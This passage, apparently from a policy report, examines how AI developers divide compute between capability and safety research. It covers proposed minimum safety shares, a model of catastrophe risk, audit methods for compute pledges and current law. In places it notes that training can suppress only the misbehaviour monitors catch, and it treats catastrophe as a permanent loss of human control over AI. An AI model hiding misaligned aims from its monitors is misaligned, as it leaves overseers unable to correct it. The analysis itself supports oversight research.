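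That is a lot to accept for the sake of alignment and security, and most of the known cost went on monitoring and containment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it was devoting more compute to understanding how its systems reason and act. This is closer to long-term research, but OpenAI did not say how much compute.

Commercial demand for alignment exists, but it is strongest for failures that have already happened. A business that sells AI agents needs to prevent the next break-in. It can give its models better aims or train away whatever behaviour its monitors catch, and customers cannot tell which it has done. If the break-ins stop, the pressure to spend more may stop too, even if the models' aims have not improved.

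### How could one tell these explanations apart?

A low share of spending on alignment is consistent with almost all of these explanations. Changes in spending and records of which requests a company turned down would be more useful evidence.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial incentives | Alignment spending rises when it helps products or follows a public failure, and falls when neither applies | OpenAI expanded monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in; no spending figures over time |
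| Too few ideas or people | Alignment teams leave compute unused and cannot fill jobs, even at high pay | OpenAI refused requests for compute, which points the other way; little on hiring |
| Leaders' doubts | Well-informed funders with nothing to sell make similar choices | Few researchers anywhere study multi-agent safety |
| Staff preferences | Research grows or shrinks as particular people join or leave | Several OpenAI researchers moved to Anthropic; no budgets from before and after |
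| Failures already hurt sales | Customers cancel or delay purchases because models misbehave, and spending follows | Costly changes at OpenAI; no sales figures |

The most useful comparison would be between alignment and other research with no immediate product. Reports that OpenAI also restricted resources for research outside language models suggest that it did not single out alignment. If its records showed that it refused compute to alignment researchers about as often as to others whose work was years from a product, that would support the commercial explanation. If it refused alignment researchers much more often, doubts about alignment in particular would be a more likely explanation. If alignment teams asked for little compute and usually got it, the main limit would seem to be a shortage of ideas or people.

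A developer could also test this deliberately by offering its alignment researchers twice their usual compute for six months, with no product goals attached, and seeing how much they used and what they learned. If much of the extra compute went unused, more chips would not help. If the researchers used it well and the company still took it back, it would be harder to blame a lack of ideas.

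## Could a pledge to fund alignment research be made binding?

If commercial incentives leave long-term alignment research short of resources, a developer could commit to a minimum, or a government could impose one. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was so ambiguous that even the team it was meant for could not tell how much compute to expect. A binding pledge needs a clearly stated amount, a way for outsiders to check it and a consequence for breaking it.

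### How much do people propose?

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that at least one-third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

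The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise if the rules worked. The starting level is low enough to be tolerable even if a company spent all of it on capabilities instead. The group also recommends piloting a minimum of 5% to 20% beforehand.

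| Share for safety | Of R&D compute | Of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 | 6% | 4% |
| AI Futures Project's starting minimum | 7% | 5% |
| Bengio and colleagues' minimum | 33% | 23% |
| AI Futures Project's full minimum | 83% | 25% |

*The first three rows assume that R&D uses 68% of all compute, as in Dean and Larsen's illustrative example, and that budgets are divided in the same way as compute. In the last row, R&D uses 30%.*

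The proposals in the last two rows would give safety a similar share of all compute but would affect capability research very differently. Bengio and colleagues would leave capability research two-thirds of the R&D budget, while the AI Futures Project's full proposal would leave it a sixth of R&D compute.

Dario Amodei has argued for more time instead of a fixed share. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says developers need to slow down enough to handle the risks, though he considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. They do not include a minimum for safety research, but Gan describes him as arguing that developers should spend the time they gain on safety.

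If a slowdown stretched 18 months of development to 30, a safety team of constant size would have two-thirds more time to work before the most capable system arrived. However, the company could move those researchers to product work, so a slowdown guarantees long-term research only if the company also protects the staff and compute assigned to that research.

### Who should give up the compute?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to find the least costly source of extra safety compute. A developer divides its compute between capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*):

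$$x + s + i = 1$$

Any increase in safety research must therefore come from capability research or customers. The rest of the model works as follows:

1. The developer starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.
2. Capability research takes it from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. With the starting split, this takes 18 months.
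3. More capable models are more dangerous. Some danger builds up each month that a model is in use, and some comes with each advance in capability, however slowly it arrives.
4. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger.
5. A regulator chooses the split that minimises total danger, within two limits. Customers can lose services worth at most 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance in capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

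The danger at any moment is

$$\lambda = (h + k \times \text{speed of progress})\,e^{-S}$$

Here *h* is the monthly danger from a model at the current level, *k* is the danger from each unit of extra capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. *H* is the total danger over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is $1 - e^{-H}$. With the starting split, *H* is about 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

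If the compute comes from customers' share, capability research stays on schedule but customers get less service. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that would be freed when that research finishes.

Whether taking compute from customers or from capability research reduces danger with a smaller loss of services depends mainly on how much of that released compute customers could use. If customers could use more than 63.5% of all compute after the 18 months, taking compute from them now loses less. If they could use less than that, taking it from capability research loses less. For example, if customers could use all the released chips, their share would rise from 45% to 95%, and a delay would postpone that gain. If they could use none, a delay would only make them wait longer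 for better models.

The threshold also depends on the share of a developer's compute that goes to capability research. If that share is more than about 64%, the extra compute for safety should come from capability research, however much compute customers could use. This is because taking one percentage point from a large research programme slows it less than taking one from a small programme.

Anthropic may be past that point. From its share registration statement, Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% includes free users and internal use as well as research, so the research share could be below 64%. Gan nevertheless concludes from these accounts that Anthropic should get extra safety compute by slowing capability work, because its customers already want more compute than it can supply.

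### How Gan's catastrophe estimate falls from 75% to 51%

Under the limit on lost services, customers could fund an increase in safety's share from 5% to 14.8% of all compute. Keeping the share at 14.8% throughout the 18 months would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so nearly tripling the share makes knowledge grow only about 36% faster. But the gains accumulate, and by the end the extra knowledge makes the remaining danger about 43% lower than it would have been.

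The fall to 51% comes from using the safety compute early. When that compute is taken from customers, the best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute on safety and returns to 5% halfway through the development of capabilities. Knowledge gained early helps with everything that follows, and customers lose less when the compute is taken early because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

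This is almost the opposite of the AI Futures Project's plan to start at 5% and work up to 25%. The group wants to start small because it is unsure how to enforce the minimum, whereas Gan assumes perfect enforcement. A pilot that started well before AI automated coding could reconcile the two, because the rules might then be ready when the large early share was most useful.

Gan also asks whether a regulator should commit to a fixed split before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tests 13 possibilities, such as safety research being less productive than expected or its findings losing value for stronger models. In the ten where safety work does not also improve capabilities, the best fixed split came within 0.15 percentage points of the best split chosen with full information. This makes uncertainty about the productivity of safety research a poor reason to delay a pledge.

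A fixed split can perform worse if safety work also improves capabilities. In the worst of these cases, the probability of catastrophe was 5.9 percentage points higher than with full information, assuming customers could use all the released chips. Knowing in advance whether safety work would improve capabilities would have eliminated this increase, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it at all. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a safety project also improves capabilities.

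These results are weak evidence for any particular percentage. The 75% starting probability is a judgement from the AI Futures Project's worked example. If the probability starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so the model assumes that such research works. It also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. If the danger continues, the fixed split leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

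The threshold depends heavily on how customers value extra service. If the benefit of extra service levels off faster than Gan's main version assumes, the compute should come from capability research, even if customers could use every released chip. If it levels off more slowly, the compute should come from customers' share, even if they could use none of the released chips.

The model is most useful as a general illustration that a safety pledge can require very different sacrifices depending on who gives up the compute, and that early compute may be more useful than the same share later. It covers only one developer and assumes that developer has no interests of its own and cannot cheat. Real developers have good reasons to want their existing work to count toward a pledge.

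### How could outsiders check a pledge?

Current records may not be good enough. Anthropic told investors that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week, Gan notes. Dean and Larsen propose a more systematic procedure:

1. **Log.** The developer records every job's chip-hours, chip type, time and owner or account. Research jobs also include the code and datasets, with links to any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it started.
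2. **Classify.** The developer converts different chips to a common unit. AI systems and people then separate capability research from other R&D, and the developer estimates how much compute was idle.
3. **Disclose.** It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that it says did not advance capabilities. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be in the sample.
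4. **Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample would make large-scale mislabelling risky. If 5% of the compute in the non-capabilities category really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would have about a 79% chance of including at least one such project. If only 1% were mislabelled, the chance would be 26% for each report, but close to 100% over a year of fortnightly reports. The auditor would still have to recognise the project as capability research, which is why access to the code and data matters.

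Auditors of a compute pledge could also start with the largest jobs, since small ones make little difference to the total. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests the same approach for inspectors enforcing limits on AI research.

#### Why mixed work counts as capability research

Dean and Larsen count mixed work as capability research because they mainly worry that a developer might use compute labelled as something else to make its models more capable. They admit that a precise definition is hard to write, but think the exact wording matters little as long as it prevents this.

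Dean and Larsen's rule would also help protect a safety pledge from relabelling. Suppose a developer has promised 20% of its compute to safety but spends only 4% on purely safety research and another 16% on a training stage that teaches models both to write code and to be honest. By calling that stage safety research, it could meet its pledge without changing how it uses its compute. Under the rule, the safety share would stay at 4%.

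Like Anthropic's own counting rule, this one gives no credit for alignment work built into ordinary training, so a company might move researchers away from its main models just to make their work count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly recommends that methods for measuring the cost of developing a model be hard to game without discouraging responsible risk management. For a safety pledge, one answer would be to publish mixed work as a separate figure, which would not count towards the minimum but would let outsiders see that the work existed.

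A developer could also move capability research outside its own records. If it paid another company to generate training data, the compute would not appear in its total, and safety's share of that total would rise. Dean and Larsen count external compute among the loopholes that worry them most and want companies to state explicitly that they are not using it. The AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

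#### Is a 6% error small enough?

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try hard to evade it. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then.

Whether that is accurate enough for a safety pledge depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means 6% of all compute, a developer that reported spending 4% on safety might have spent nothing, while one that reported 25% would have spent at least 19%. If it means 6% of the reported figure, a reported 4% would be accurate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. With the larger error, auditing could enforce the AI Futures Project's full minimum but not its starting one.

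Publication could make such fine distinctions less important. The AI Futures Project's main proposal would require developers to publish all the results, and nearly all the code, from the compute they count towards the safety minimum. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work.

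However, companies might then keep their best models and production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant. The proposal therefore lets researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more. Some findings would also be dangerous to publish, such as new ways around a bioweapons filter. The proposal also lets a company meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety non-profits, which could avoid part of this problem. Donations would be harder to take back than an internal budget, but outside researchers might lack access to the newest models.

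### How have outside checks worked so far?

No outside auditor appears to have publicly checked a developer's safety share. The closest precedent is METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

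*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received from Anthropic, which included training compute in each domain, unreleased models' test scores and forecasts for a future model. An auditor checking a safety pledge would need similar records. Cost does not seem to be a serious obstacle either, as permanent audit teams at five developers would employ only about a dozen people in total.

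METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 times if the calculation includes other developers' models. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, a fixed share of compute for safety will produce less and less safety progress for each advance in capability.

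Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Japanese-language report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, said that the team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto publication of the team's risk analysis. These terms were better than those for METR's October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. But Anthropic chose to grant this access, and it could decide not to renew it if it came under pressure.

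Compute data may be the hardest evidence to publish. Anthropic cited compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. An auditor could still check a pledge without making individual computing jobs public. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and an auditor could similarly report whether the company had met its minimum over the past quarter.

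Inside access can also reveal differences between what a company publishes and what it believes. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The gap was small, but a safety share reported as just above the minimum could be just as uncertain.

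METR has also published unfavourable conclusions. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. A critical review can embarrass a company, but a binding pledge would need a more definite penalty.

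### What does the law require?

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover matters such as risk thresholds, protections and internal governance, but the law sets no minimum for safety spending, staff or compute. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the framework, and each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

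A developer could make a voluntary pledge more binding by putting it in this framework. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing compute disclosures there at first, then moving them to a channel with greater liability, such as financial reports. They think even the risk of making a false statement would lead chief executives and boards to check their companies' figures more carefully.

SB 53 would still be a weak guarantee. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. The compute OpenAI pledged in 2023 was potentially worth more than $1 billion, so the fine would be at most 0.1% of what the company saved by breaking its pledge. Having to explain the change publicly might deter a developer more than the fine.

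The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with resources more directly. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing systemic risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. But the code does not set a percentage, and it ties those resources to the risks of the developer's own models. A company could probably satisfy it with evaluations, safeguards and security while doing very little long-term alignment research.

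In another set of commitments, the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls. As Gan notes, this agreement doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research either.

Existing rules offer ways to publish and enforce a pledge, but the developer decides its size. Setting a minimum would require new legislation or a regulator with the power to impose one. The state lawsuits against OpenAI, which cite its unmet compute pledge, may show whether courts will treat a broken safety promise as deceptive without such a law.

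### Would a quota reward spending instead of results?

A developer could meet a compute quota by running large, pointless experiments. It could also satisfy an auditor with poorly designed safety work. Rewarding what is easy to measure could draw effort away from what matters, as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers. The risk is greater for alignment research because some of it needs very little compute.

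The alternative is to regulate risk directly, which the AI Futures Project considers the best approach in principle. Several outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's operations, and the government would set a limit, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Companies could meet the limit in whatever way worked best, for example by using safer but less efficient systems or withdrawing a model that misbehaved, neither of which would count toward a compute quota.

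But a risk limit depends on judgements that nobody can check until it is too late. Companies would put pressure on assessors, and a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. A limit on current risk might also do little for research that will take years to produce results, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. A developer could stay below the limit by monitoring today's models closely while neglecting the problem of controlling their successors.

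IFP, a US think tank, proposes a conditional version in which companies would get incentives to move resources away from certain kinds of automated AI research only after that research had passed a danger threshold. This avoids slowing progress without a clear reason, but it suits long-term research poorly. Work that has to wait for the threshold may start with little time left to finish it, and Gan's model suggests that early work is the most valuable.

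A quota therefore makes the most sense for long-term alignment research, where results are hard to measure and other rules provide little incentive. Product safety and catastrophic-risk evaluation produce results that outsiders can test sooner, so rules for them can rely more on outcomes. Even for long-term work, a regulator could check the quota against changes in capabilities. The AI Futures Project proposes measuring capabilities regularly and adjusting the minimum shares in response. If a developer's models kept improving at full speed while it reported putting most of its R&D compute into safety, an auditor would have good reason to recheck which work it had labeled as safety.

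A pledge could also avoid rewarding waste by guaranteeing researchers access to compute instead of requiring them to use it. The developer would reserve a stated amount for long-term alignment, let other teams borrow whatever the researchers did not need, and report how much compute the researchers requested and how much the developer refused. If most of the reserve went unused, that would be evidence that it was too large. At OpenAI, such a report would have revealed the refused requests while the Superalignment team still existed.
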